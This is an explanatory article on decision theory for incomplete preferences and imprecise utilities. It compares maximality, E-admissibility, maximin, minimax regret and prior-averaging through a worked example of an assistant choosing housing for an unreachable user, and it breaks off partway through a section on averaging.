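# Decision rules for acting on incomplete preference orders and imprecise utilities

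## Choosing for someone whose wants are only partly known

Decision rules for incomplete preferences are methods of choosing for someone when the chooser doesn't know enough about that person's wants to rank all the options. They belong to decision theory, the study of how to choose well, and they matter to anyone who acts for others, such as a trustee, a doctor, a program that configures products for customers, or an AI assistant whose user is away. The rules apply when the usual advice, to choose whatever the person would want most, does not single out an option.

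How well an agent chooses for people can depend a good deal on what it knows about their wants. Heart transplantation is a current example. A policy for allocating donor hearts has to balance survival after the operation against deaths on the waiting list, geographic ease and equity, and it is hard to say in advance how much each should count. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant roughly 40 questions about which of two outcomes they preferred, and used the answers to derive a numerical measure of what the group wanted. On that measure, the existing US policy achieves 0.66 of the best result possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for the measure achieves 0.95.

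### Preference orders and utility functions

A preference order ranks options by how much someone wants them. The options are usually mutually exclusive, by the convention described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The order is complete if, for any two options, the person wants one more than the other or wants both equally. It is incomplete if at least two options are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other and they do not rank equally.

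Most of decision theory assumes that preferences are complete. The assumption is useful, especially in economics, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in many everyday cases people neither have nor need complete preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern included completeness in their axioms for choice under risk, but *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) quotes them as finding it "very dubious" that the idealisation is appropriate.

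A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. When outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. Under risk, their sizes matter too, because the agent ranks options by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Multiplying a whole utility function by ten changes no ranking, so the choice of unit is arbitrary. This is harmless with one function but can cause problems with several.

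A single utility function always yields a complete order, because any two numbers can be compared. Representing an incomplete order therefore requires a set of functions. Cailloux and Destercke trace the idea of dropping completeness back at least to Robert Aumann in 1962. They also describe the version that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004, in which one lottery ranks above another if its expected utility is higher under every function in the set. If it is higher under some functions and lower under others, the order leaves the pair unranked.

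### Why a few answers leave many utility functions possible

The feasible utility set U, which is usually large, contains all the utility functions that fit what the agent knows about the person's wants. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, studied software that configures a product for a customer, and observed that users may have neither the ability nor the patience to state their utilities in full. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, cite the size of utility functions as another obstacle. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion combinations, and nobody will put a number on each. The software can get bounds instead. In a small example from Boutilier and colleagues, one pairing of features is worth between 9 and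 17, and another between 5 and 8. U then contains every utility function that respects these bounds.

Comparisons narrow U in a different way. Suppose that a person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of its attributes, with unknown weights w. If the person prefers outcome x to outcome y, the weighted sum for x must be larger, so (x − y)·w > 0. Each answer therefore rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. Zilberstein and colleagues show that locating the weights to within an error ε takes a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to d·log(1/ε), where d is the number of attributes. This number grows without limit as ε shrinks, so a finite interview generally leaves a region of possible weights rather than a single point.

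This is the easy case because it assumes that utility is a weighted sum. The same authors prove that if utility may be any function that never falls when an attribute improves, finding the outcome that maximizes the sum of two such functions can require communication exponential in the number of attributes. U is therefore manageable largely because we assume a form for the person's utility function that the person never stated. If that assumption is wrong, U may not contain the true function.

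In an example from Cailloux and Destercke, options have scores on three criteria, and the agent knows from a single answer only that the person prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0). The agent also assumes that when two options have the same score on a criterion, changing that shared score does not affect how they compare. It can then infer that the person prefers (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0). It cannot infer a preference between (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2), because some orders that fit the answer rank the first higher and others the second.

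Observing what people do runs into the same difficulty, and more data may not resolve it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied how reward functions are learned in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function scores each step of a task, and the total, usually with later steps discounted, serves as a utility. No number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, and no number of comparisons can distinguish two that rank all courses of action identically.

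*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an analyst can always fit observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, though this explains nothing. Rewards that fit the same observations can also imply different behaviour in a new environment, which is where an agent acting for someone needs to rely on them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) concerns a version of this problem in robotics, where human teaching leaves some features of the task underspecified, so the person's true weights stay unknown.

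Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent does not need to identify the true function if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. Boutilier and colleagues think that in many cases, if not most, a very partial specification is enough to find an optimal decision. The choice becomes difficult when the best option differs between functions in U.

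### A lease that runs out

The rules can disagree even in a small example. An assistant must choose a person's housing before a deadline and cannot reach the person. It has two candidates for the person's utility function: u1, which emphasizes the commute, and u2, which emphasizes being near family. It does not know how the person would balance the two, so U contains every weighted average w·u1 + (1 − w)·u2, with w from 0 to 1.

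| Option | u1 (commute) | u2 (family) | Utility at weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: flat near work | 12 | 0 | 12w |
| B: flat near family | 0 | 6 | 6(1 − w) |
| N: keep the present lease | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D: renew the lease at a higher rent | 2 | 2 | 2 |

N is also the default option, meaning what happens if the assistant does nothing.

An option is dominated when another available option is better under every utility function in U. N dominates D because N is worth 3 and D is worth 2 at every value of w. The assistant can therefore rule out D without learning more about the person.

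No such argument removes A, B or N. From best to worst, u1 ranks them A, N, B and u2 ranks them B, N, A. For any two of the three, one function in U ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher, so all three are mutually incomparable. They are not tied. If N and A were tied, any improvement to N would make it better than A. But if the landlord added something that raised N to (3.1, 3.1), A would still rank above N under u1 and below it under u2.

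An option is best according to some utility function, and U contains infinitely many of them. The best option is A at w = 1 and B at w = 0. Telling the agent to choose the best option therefore means nothing until something selects a function or the agent adopts a criterion that works on the whole of U. Boutilier and colleagues explain that a decision system cannot maximise utility because it does not have the utility function, so it must use some other criterion, given only that the function lies in the set.

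One more fact about the person might not help the assistant choose. Suppose it finds an old message in which the person preferred B to N. Then 6(1 − w) > 3, so w is below 1/2, which rules out half of U. But the flat near work still has the higher utility at w = 0.4, by 4.8 to 3.6, while the flat near family has the higher utility at w = 0.2, by 4.8 to 2.4. A message in which the person preferred N to D would rule out nothing, since every function in U already ranks N above D.

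There may also be no true w to find. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant that has to learn utilities only the human knows, and they allow the human to have two competing utilities. A person forced to choose combines them by the same formula, w·ν1 + (1 − w)·ν2, but the weight is implicit and may vary from one decision to the next. The table is the same whether the range of w reflects the assistant's ignorance or a real absence of ranking in the person, and the assistant needs a rule in both cases.

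### Four rules, and where they came from

Maximality permits every option that no other single option dominates, here A, B and N. E-admissibility permits every option that is best under at least one utility function in U, here A and B. Maximin picks N, the option whose lowest utility over U is highest. Minimax regret picks A, the option whose largest regret over U is smallest. Regret under a utility function is the utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen.

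All four rules reject D, but that is the only result they share. Maximin requires doing nothing, maximality allows it, and E-admissibility and minimax regret exclude it. Maximality and E-admissibility also leave the assistant with a list of options, but it has to sign one lease.

Decision theorists first framed these rules for a different kind of ignorance, in which the chooser knows the utilities and lacks the probabilities. Troffaes (2006), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, illustrates it with a coin whose chance of heads lies somewhere between 28% and 70%, and six bets on the toss. Four of them matter here:

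| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Bet 2 has the highest expected utility if the chance of heads is below 2/5, bet 3 if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and bet 1 if it is above 2/3. A chooser who insists on a single probability has to make one up, and the choice of bet then depends on that made-up number. Of the six bets, maximality permits 1, 2, 3 and 5, E-admissibility permits 1, 2 and 3, and maximin permits only 5. Like the present lease in the housing example, bet 5 is not the best bet at any probability in the range, but no single bet dominates it and its worst case is better than any other bet's.

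The philosopher Isaac Levi, who championed E-admissibility, called such a set of probabilities a credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) explains that a credal set may not give a unique expected utility, so the chooser cannot simply maximise it. Boutilier and colleagues met the same obstacle with unknown utilities. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) presents E-admissibility and maximality as two generalisations of expected utility maximisation, and they generally give different answers. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed maximin for cases where there is no information about probabilities.

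The arithmetic is almost the same for unknown utilities as for unknown events. If p is the chance of heads, a bet's expected payoff is p times its payoff on heads plus (1 − p) times its payoff on tails. In the housing example, w replaces p, and the two candidate utility functions replace heads and tails. In 2006, Boutilier and colleagues reported that researchers had long studied minimax regret for unknown states of nature but had only recently applied it to a system's uncertainty about its user's utilities. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004) describe the same step in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*. They use the term "strict uncertainty" for the situation shared by both cases, in which the agent knows a set that contains the truth but has no probabilities over its members.

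Moving from a coin to a person changes two things. First, a person can answer questions once the assistant can reach them, so an agent may be able to shrink U before it commits. Second, Troffaes measures all payoffs on one fixed utility scale, whichever way the coin lands, but two candidate utility functions for a person have no common unit. Comparing the 12 in the housing table with the 6 makes sense only after someone has chosen a common unit.

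## Not knowing a ranking and there being none to know

The assistant's set U looks the same whether or not the person has a settled view of how much the commute matters compared with family. If the person has a settled view, the assistant may be able to learn it by asking, but otherwise there is none to learn.

Philosophers have a standard argument that someone who prefers neither of two options does not always like them equally, and so may really lack a view about how they rank.

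### The small-improvement argument

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates the argument with a story from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student of Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother, and he found neither option better. The argument has four premises:

1. The student does not prefer fighting to staying, or staying to fighting.
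2. He prefers a slightly improved version of fighting, in which he contributes a little more, to the original version.
3. He does not prefer the improved version of fighting to staying.
4. If he ranked fighting and staying equally, he would prefer anything better than fighting to staying.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that the student does not rank the two equally. Adding premise 1 implies that they are incomparable for him (Wang's word is "incommensurable"). Premise 4 is a form of transitivity that also holds for weights. If two bags balance and someone adds a gram to one, that bag becomes heavier than the other. Premise 3 is the contentious one because it relies on what the student would report about himself.

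Suppose the landlord instead improves the flat near work, raising its utilities from (12, 0) to (13, 1). At weight w the flat (A) is then worth 1 + 12w, so the present lease (N), worth 3, is better whenever w is below 1/6, compared with 1/4 before. The two options remain incomparable, as they did when the landlord improved the lease. The flat would need a utility above 3 under u2 to dominate the lease.

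The test rules out a tie in U, but it doesn't show whether the person is indifferent. If their weight is 0.4, they prefer the flat, by 4.8 to 3. If it is exactly 1/4, they are indifferent. The assistant gets the same test result in both cases.

Asking the person is a better test. If they prefer the improved flat to the old one but won't rank either against the lease, they are not indifferent between the old flat and the lease. But they might still have a ranking that they cannot identify.

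### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Some philosophers and decision theorists hold a view called epistemicism, on which hard choices are always hard because of ignorance. The student prefers one option, or ranks them equally, but cannot tell which. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without arguing at length. The main argument against it is that the choice would seem just as hard if the student could foresee exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. But this foresight would remove only his ignorance of the consequences, and an epistemicist can reply that he still wouldn't know how much he cares about each of them.

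In a model from Benavoli and colleagues, a person with a complete ranking could pass the test. The person has a single utility function but cannot distinguish two options whose utilities differ by σ or less. Suppose σ is 1, the lease has utility 3, and the improvement raises the flat from 2.8 to 3.2. The person ranks the old flat below the lease and the improved flat above it, but cannot see either fact. Strictly, the model implies that they would also miss the difference between the two versions of the flat. In practice, most people can see that a flat is better than the same flat at a higher rent. Benavoli and colleagues treat this as limited discernment, and count options as properly incomparable only when a person has several competing utility functions.

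Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. The philosopher John Broome has defended this view of incommensurability. On one common account of vagueness, a statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its terms precise. In the housing example, each value of w is one way of making "better" precise. "The flat is better than the lease" is then neither true nor false, but "one is better, or they are equal" is true, because each value of w gives a complete order. This view therefore keeps completeness as a general principle while allowing that no particular ranking of the two is true. It changes how we describe the person more than it changes the assistant's problem, since U still contains functions that rank the options in opposite ways.

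The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but she denies that comparison has failed. She argues for a fourth relation, parity, which holds when the values behind two options are in the same "neighbourhood" but have no fixed rate of exchange. Options on a par still count as incomparable in the sense used here. Chang's view matters most for how to choose between them, because she suggests that it is never intrinsically permissible to do so arbitrarily. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona.

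No behavioural test singles out any one of these positions. The small-improvement argument is good evidence that the options are not ranked equally, but deciding whether the ranking is unknown or doesn't exist depends on philosophical argument and on how much we trust people's reports about themselves.

### What asking can settle

Suppose the person does have a weight, w = 0.4, and the assistant reaches them. It asks whether they would rather have the flat near work or the flat near family. They choose the flat near work, which implies that w is above 1/3. At any such weight the flat near work is worth more than 4, so it also beats the lease, and the assistant doesn't need to ask anything else.

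If the person has no weight, we cannot find one by asking questions. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose model Wang adopts, hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer the first and also permissible to prefer the second. On this view, each function in U represents a ranking that the person could reasonably adopt. The functions are not guesses about the person's true utility function, because there isn't one.

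Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the person would accept any weight from 0.3 to 0.45 as fair and reject the rest. The assistant starts with the range from 0 to 1 and can narrow it to this one by asking good questions. Within the narrower range, the flat near work is worth between 3.6 and 5.4 and the flat near family between 3.3 and 4.2, so both dominate the lease, which is worth 3. The two flats stay incomparable, because the flat near family is better at 0.3 and the flat near work is better at 0.45. Once the assistant has reached this range, further questions about w would waste the person's time.

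Wang and Chang agree that people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, coming to prefer one option without learning any new facts about it. A question from the assistant may prompt someone to do this. The person's answer is then sincere and the assistant can act on it, but the assistant would be wrong to assume that the person had this preference all along and to reinterpret their earlier choices accordingly.

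### What forced answers do to the data

Many methods of learning preferences show people two options and record which one they pick, so people cannot say that they have no ranking. Benavoli and colleagues work out what data a learner gets when the person answering is fully rational but has two utility functions.

In their model, the person draws a fresh weight w for each forced comparison. The weights come from a Beta distribution, a family of probability curves on the range from 0 to 1. It has mean t and a strength s, and a larger s keeps the weights closer to t. The chance that the person chooses x over y then depends on a ratio:

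- The numerator is the amount by which x is better than y at the average weight t.
- The denominator is the spread of the weights, τ, multiplied by the size of the gap between x's advantage under u1 and its advantage under u2. The spread τ is the square root of t(1 − t)/s.

The normal curve converts this ratio into a probability. A ratio of 0 gives 50%, a ratio of 1 gives 84%, and a ratio of 2 gives 98%.

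The denominator works like the amount of noise in the answer. If x is better under one utility and worse under the other, the two advantages have opposite signs and the gap between them is large. If x is better by the same amount under both, the gap is zero and the answer never varies. Applied to the housing options, with an average weight of 0.3 and a spread of 0.1, the formula gives these results:

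| Forced choice | Advantage of first option under u1 | Advantage of first option under u2 | Chance of choosing the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| N or D | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| A or N | 9 | −3 | 69% |
| Improved A or N | 10 | −2 | 91% |
| B or N | −3 | 3 | 98% |
| A or B | 12 | −6 | 37% |

This person never makes a mistake about the dominated option D. Yet they can choose A over B, then B over N, then N over A, because the third weight they draw is lower than the first two. To a learner that assumes a complete ranking, they look like someone who has a single utility function and makes random errors.

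The result assumes that s is large, because Benavoli and colleagues replace the Beta distribution with a normal one, which is accurate when the weights cluster tightly around their mean. If the person swung between caring only about the commute and caring only about family, the normal curve would have the wrong shape. It also extends below 0 and above 1, so the formula can give a tiny chance of error when one option is better under both utilities by different amounts. The Beta distribution gives no chance of error in that case. Benavoli and colleagues add that other ways of settling forced comparisons can also make a rational person look noisy, so the general point does not depend on this mechanism.

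A learner with enough repeated answers could detect this distortion. A common model of noisy choice assumes one utility function and the same amount of noise in every comparison, which makes the ratios additive. The ratio for A over N is 0.5 and the ratio for N over B is −2, so the ratio for A over B would have to be −1.5, and the person would choose A over B only 7% of the time. The figure in the table is 37%. The learner could infer from this discrepancy that constant noise alone does not explain the answers, but it could not infer that the person lacks a ranking. Someone with a true weight of 0.3, who misjudged it by the same spread each time, would produce identical data.

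Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual procedure for aligning language models with human preferences is "flawed from the start", because it generally forces annotators to choose. In their model, the apparent noise also affects whether an assistant has reason to defer to the person. Their remedy is to let people keep both options. They simulated a person who has two utility functions and keeps both options whenever the functions conflict. For example, the simulated person kept both an option with utilities of 9.47 and 3.05 and another with utilities of 9.1 and 8.88. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a learner that allowed for two utility functions recovered both, up to changes that preserve each function's ranking of the options. Real people may be less consistent about when they decline to choose, but the simulation shows that "both" can be an informative answer.

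### Whether an optimiser can find options incomparable

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot identify incomparable options, because their designers build them to optimise. Agents with several objectives usually use one of two methods, and Wang claims that neither captures incomparability. Scalarised optimisation gives each objective a weight and adds the weighted scores into a single number. Pareto optimisation keeps every option that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another.

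The claim about scalarised optimisation is correct, since a single set of weights defines a single utility function. When w is 1/4, A and N tie at 3. At every other weight, one of them is better.

Pareto optimisation fails differently, by treating preference, indifference and the lack of a ranking alike. In the housing example, it discards D and keeps A, B and N whether a person prefers A, is indifferent between A and N, or cannot rank them. Wang gives the example of two bundles, one with 3 apples and 4 oranges and the other with 1 apple and 7 oranges. Neither has more of both fruits, whether a consumer is indifferent between them or has no ranking. In a more extreme case, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be Pareto optimal, although the choice between them is easy.

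Wang also claims that no later step in the process can make the distinction either, so any agent designed as an optimiser cannot identify hard choices. This seems too strong, and Wang's own proposal is a counterexample. Wang proposes giving an agent several scalarised models with slightly different weights. If one option scores higher in every model, the agent prefers it. If the options score equally in every model, the agent is indifferent. If the models rank the options differently, the agent classes the choice as hard. Every model in this ensemble is an ordinary optimiser. The unanimity requirement is essentially the one that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok used to represent incomplete orders in 2004.

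The number of hard choices the agent finds then depends on which weights the designer puts in the ensemble. Two models with weights of 0.24 and 0.26 rank A and N differently, since A is worth 2.88 in one and 3.12 in the other. But both rank the improved flat, worth 3.88 in one and 4.12 in the other, well above the lease. Models with weights of 0 and 1 would still rank the improved flat and the lease differently. Wang wants the weights to cover the permissible trade-offs, but presents the proposal as conceptual and does not test it.

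Wang also contrasts the ensemble with robust optimisation, which assumes that a correct set of weights exists and that the agent is uncertain about it, whereas the ensemble assumes that there is no correct set. The weights therefore mean different things, but this doesn't help an agent discover which situation it is in, because the models disagree about A and N in both.

The weights are also hard to infer from behaviour. Wang points out that someone who chose Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until they preferred it. Wang also doubts that surveys could solve this by offering "incommensurable" as an answer, because respondents would have to distinguish it from indifference and from uncertainty. This doubt seems justified for uncertainty about one's own values but too pessimistic for indifference, since a survey can ask respondents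 to compare A and N, then ask again with A slightly improved, without using any special vocabulary.

### The case against assuming complete preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI researchers should stop treating people's preferences as complete. They start from the plurality of values. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. The two options are good and bad in such different ways that it may make no sense to call either better. A utility function assumes that the person has already settled the trade-off. The paper also cites experiments (Cettolin and Riedl 2019; Nielsen and Rigotti 2023) as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete, and concludes that utility functions are at best approximations.

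Their account of where preferences come from also explains how gaps arise. In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters, such as freedom or security, then tries to combine these evaluations into one ranking, and finally decides. The second step can leave some pairs unranked. If that is right, an assistant that looks for a stored ranking of every pair may be looking for something the person never constructed.

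Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute preferential gaps to plural values and discuss limited mental resources separately. They also argue that rationality does not require the global coherence that expected utility theory demands, so a gap need not be an error for an assistant to correct. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's objection that they treat incommensurability as a kind of bounded rationality, meaning a product of limited time or mental capacity.

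An epistemicist could accept all the experimental results and still insist that each participant had a hidden ranking. The case is therefore stronger as advice about designing agents than as a proof about people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also acknowledge a practical drawback. Utility functions are compact, whereas a bare list of comparisons gives little guidance in new situations. They suggest alternatives that keep some of the compactness, such as rewards with several components and utilities given as intervals.

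An agent can use these representations to recognise a gap in a ranking, but not to decide which option to choose. Allowing for gaps is still less risky than assuming a complete ranking. If an assistant wrongly assumes a complete ranking, it may set w to 1/2, rent the flat near work and never learn that it invented the trade-off. If it wrongly allows for a gap, it keeps an extra option on its list and may ask an unnecessary question.

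## Sets of utility functions, their units, and averaging over them

An assistant can store a ranking with gaps as a set of utility functions. Take two lotteries x and y, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The set U represents the person's preferences if

x is at least as good as y exactly when E[u(x)] ≥ E[u(y)] for every u in U,

where E[u(x)] is the expected utility of x under u.

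In the housing example, suppose one lottery gives equal chances of the present lease and the flat near work, and another gives equal chances of the more expensive lease and the flat near work. Their expected utilities under u1 and u2 are (7.5, 1.5) and (7, 1). The assistant can infer that the person prefers the lottery with the present lease, though it never asked about lotteries.

### Orders that a set of functions can represent

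Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out which orders have such a set. The order must be transitive and must treat every lottery as at least as good as itself, but it need not be complete. It must also satisfy two axioms:

- Independence: if p is at least as good as q, then mixing both with the same third lottery r in the same proportions preserves this. For any λ between 0 and 1, λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r.
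- Continuity: if two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, and each member of the first is at least as good as the matching member of the second, then p is at least as good as q.

The theorem also requires the outcomes to form a compact metric space, which any finite list of outcomes does. An order on lotteries over such outcomes satisfies the axioms if and only if some closed, convex set of continuous utility functions represents it. The axioms are the standard ones for an ordinary expected utility function, but without completeness and with a slightly stronger continuity axiom.

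In 1962, Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the person has. The average of u1 and u2 at w = 1/2 is one such function. It gives A, B, N and D the values 6, 3, 3 and 2, so it correctly ranks N above D. But it also ranks A above B, and you can't tell from the four values, as you can from the set of utility functions, that the person prefers N to D but not A to B.

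Many different sets represent the same order. Dubra and colleagues show that the order stays the same if we multiply any function in U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include sums of functions already in U. In the housing example, u1 and u2 alone represent the same order as the set of all their weighted averages. So we cannot tell from a person's preferences between lotteries, however detailed, whether u2 should run from 0 to 6 or from 0 to 18.

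*Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) defines strict preference differently. Suppose the landlord offers the present lease with a spare room for visiting relatives, worth (3, 4) instead of (3, 3). For Dubra and colleagues, the person prefers the spare room, because it is at least as good under every function and better under some. But an agent that maximised u1 alone would be indifferent and might turn it down. Under Evren's definition, a person prefers p to q only if p has the higher expected utility under every function in U, and is indifferent only if the two are equal under every function. His main axiom is a different continuity condition, which requires that if p is better than q, then every lottery close enough to p is also better than q, and p is better than every lottery close enough to q.

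In return, U can be compact, which for a finite list of outcomes means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Suppose that U is also convex and that the agent can choose any mixture of the options on its menu. Then the undominated options are exactly those that are best under at least one function in U, so the agent can find them all by maximising one function at a time. In the representation of Dubra and colleagues, this method can fail. A function on the edge of U, such as u1, can select an option even though the agent prefers another one on the menu. If we remove the edges to prevent this, some undominated options may no longer be best under any function.

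The housing menu contains four leases and no lotteries between them, so Evren's result does not apply to it, and N is undominated even though it isn't best under any of the functions. Evren acknowledges that an improvement that helps under some functions and hurts under none, such as the spare room, doesn't count as a strict improvement. He thinks this is reasonable if the representation is a tool for analysis rather than a standard of rationality. But I expect most people would want the spare room, so a sensible program choosing someone's home would check for such improvements separately.

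An assistant may also be unsure how likely the outcomes are. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from axioms that cover beliefs and wants together. This gives a convex set of expected utilities in which the value of an outcome can depend on the event that produces it. Nau needs a stronger axiom to separate every member of the set into a probability and a utility.

### How answers shape the set

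Each comparison puts a linear constraint on U. For example, a preference for B over N limited w to less than 1/2. If the assistant doesn't assume that utility is a weighted average of u1 and u2, that preference still implies u(B) − u(N) > 0.

People can sometimes also say how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, combine ordinary comparisons with comparisons between exchanges. Suppose the person says that moving from the present lease to the flat near family is a bigger gain than moving from the dearer lease to the present one. Then u(B) − u(N) > u(N) − u(D), which is also linear. In the housing example it gives 3 − 6w > 1, so w < 1/3. At any such weight the flat near family is best, which the plain comparison of B with N did not settle.

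Jansen and colleagues call a collection of such answers consistent if at least one utility function fits them all.

A bound answer instead limits the utility of a single outcome. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses the standard gamble, which needs one outcome that is best under every function and one that is worst. For housing, these could be an ideal flat close to both work and family, with a utility of 1, and no home at all, with a utility of 0. The assistant asks whether the person would rather have the present lease for certain or a gamble with a chance l of the ideal flat and a chance 1 − l of no home. The gamble's expected utility is l, so if the person keeps the lease when l is 0.5 but takes the gamble when l is 0.9, the utility of the lease lies between 0.5 and 0.9.

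Bounds on the utilities of several outcomes form a box, in which each utility can vary without affecting the others. A comparison between two outcomes constrains their utilities jointly. If the utility of the lease is between 0.5 and 0.9 and that of the flat near family is between 0.4 and 0.8, the box contains functions that rank them either way. Learning that the person prefers the flat removes every function that ranks the lease at least as high. Boutilier and colleagues point out that such comparisons rule out the simplest methods of calculation, which treat each utility's upper and lower bounds independently.

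### What a change of unit does

Multiplying u2 by 3 doesn't change the preferences it represents, including preferences between lotteries. The options' utilities become A (12, 0), B (0, 18), N (3, 9) and D (2, 6).

| Rule or criterion | Original units | u2 multiplied by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Undominated | A, B, N | A, B, N |
| Best under some function in U | A, B | A, B |
| Minimax regret | A (largest regret 6) | N (largest regret 9) |
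| Highest equal-weight average | A (average 6) | B (average 9) |

Dominance cannot change, because it compares two options under one function at a time, and multiplying both sides of an inequality by 3 does not reverse it. E-admissibility does not change either, because each average of u1 and the new u2 ranks the options the same way as some average of u1 and the old u2 with a different weight. For example, A and B used to tie at w = 1/3 and now tie at w = 0.6, where both are worth 7.2 and N is worth 5.4.

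Minimax regret compares losses across utility functions. If the person cares only about family, choosing the flat near work now loses 18 instead of 6, while the largest possible loss from the lease is still 9. The average also changes, because it adds points of u1 to points of u2.

A change smaller than threefold can also alter the choice. If we multiply u2 by k, minimax regret selects A when k is below 1.5, N when it is between 1.5 and 4, and B when it is above 4. The equal-weight average switches directly from A to B at k = 2. An assistant using either rule could therefore choose different homes depending on k, which the person's preferences do not determine.

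Maximin requires the utility functions to share a common zero as well as a common unit. Adding 10 to u2 for every option changes the options to A (12, 10), B (0, 16), N (3, 13) and D (2, 12), and maximin then selects A instead of N. Regret does not change, because it subtracts one utility from another under the same function. The ranking by average does not change either, because every option's average rises by the same amount.

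### Choosing a common scale

Normalisation fixes the zero and unit of each function in U by giving two chosen outcomes the same pair of values under every function. Evren proves that any two lotteries can be used, provided that the same one has higher expected utility under every function. Once we fix their values, the largest set that represents the order is unique.

N and D are the only two of the four housing options that u1 and u2 rank the same way. Both functions put N one point above D, so normalising by this pair leaves the original units unchanged, and minimax regret picks A. If someone had multiplied u2 by 3, normalising by N and D would undo it.

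The ideal flat and no home give another answer. Suppose they are worth 12 and −12 under u1, and 6 and −2 under u2, perhaps because someone with nowhere to live could stay with family. The gap is 24 points under u1 but only 8 under u2. Stretching both gaps to run from 0 to 1 therefore triples u2 relative to u1:

| Option | Normalised u1 | Normalised u2 | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
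| A | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| N | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| D | 0.583 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.542 |

Minimax regret now picks the lease and the average picks the flat near family, as in the threefold example. Both normalisations are consistent with all of the person's preferences. The first assumes that avoiding the higher rent matters equally under both functions, while the second assumes that having an ideal home instead of none matters equally under both.

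The standard-gamble scale at least has a clear meaning when the functions are guesses about one person. A regret of 0.375 is as bad for that person as losing a 37.5-percentage-point chance of getting the ideal flat instead of no home. It is still doubtful whether the gap between these two extremes matters equally whichever guess is true, and questions about housing cannot settle this.

Now suppose u1 and u2 belong to two partners who will share the home. Giving each a scale from 0 to 1 makes the worst outcome for one count as much as the worst outcome for the other, even if one of them would be far more vulnerable without a home. Measuring both in money instead favours a richer partner, who can usually offer more to avoid the same inconvenience. Either choice decides how much each person's interests count, so a designer who sets the units is making an ethical judgement, even if it is labelled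 as scaling in the code. The same problem arises when the functions represent competing values within one person, because the unit determines how much a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another.

### Averaging with a prior

The main rival to the set-based rules is to put a probability distribution over U, called a prior, and choose the option with the highest average utility. Boutilier discusses this rule under the name "expected expected utility" in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (2003). The agent takes an expectation over outcomes for each utility function, then another over the functions:

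EEU(x) = ∫ E[u(x)] P(u) du,

where P is the probability density over U.

Expected utility is linear in u, so for a single choice only the mean of the distribution matters. If every w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the mean is 1/2, the four options have average utilities of 6, 3, 3 and 2, and the agent chooses A. Any distribution with a mean above 1/3 would lead to the same choice. The mean function is a weighted average of u1 and u2, so averaging in this example amounts to picking one member of U and maximising it.

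The rule's main attraction is that it ranks every pair of options, so the assistant is never left with a list and no way to choose from it. It also makes choices from different menus consistent with each other. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, attributes to strict Bayesians the view that an agent should choose from every menu as though it used the same single probability. For uncertain utilities, this means using the same mean weight whether the assistant is choosing between two flats or among four options.

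Averaging also puts a value on information. Suppose every w is equally likely and the assistant can ask whether the person prefers the flat near work or the flat near family:

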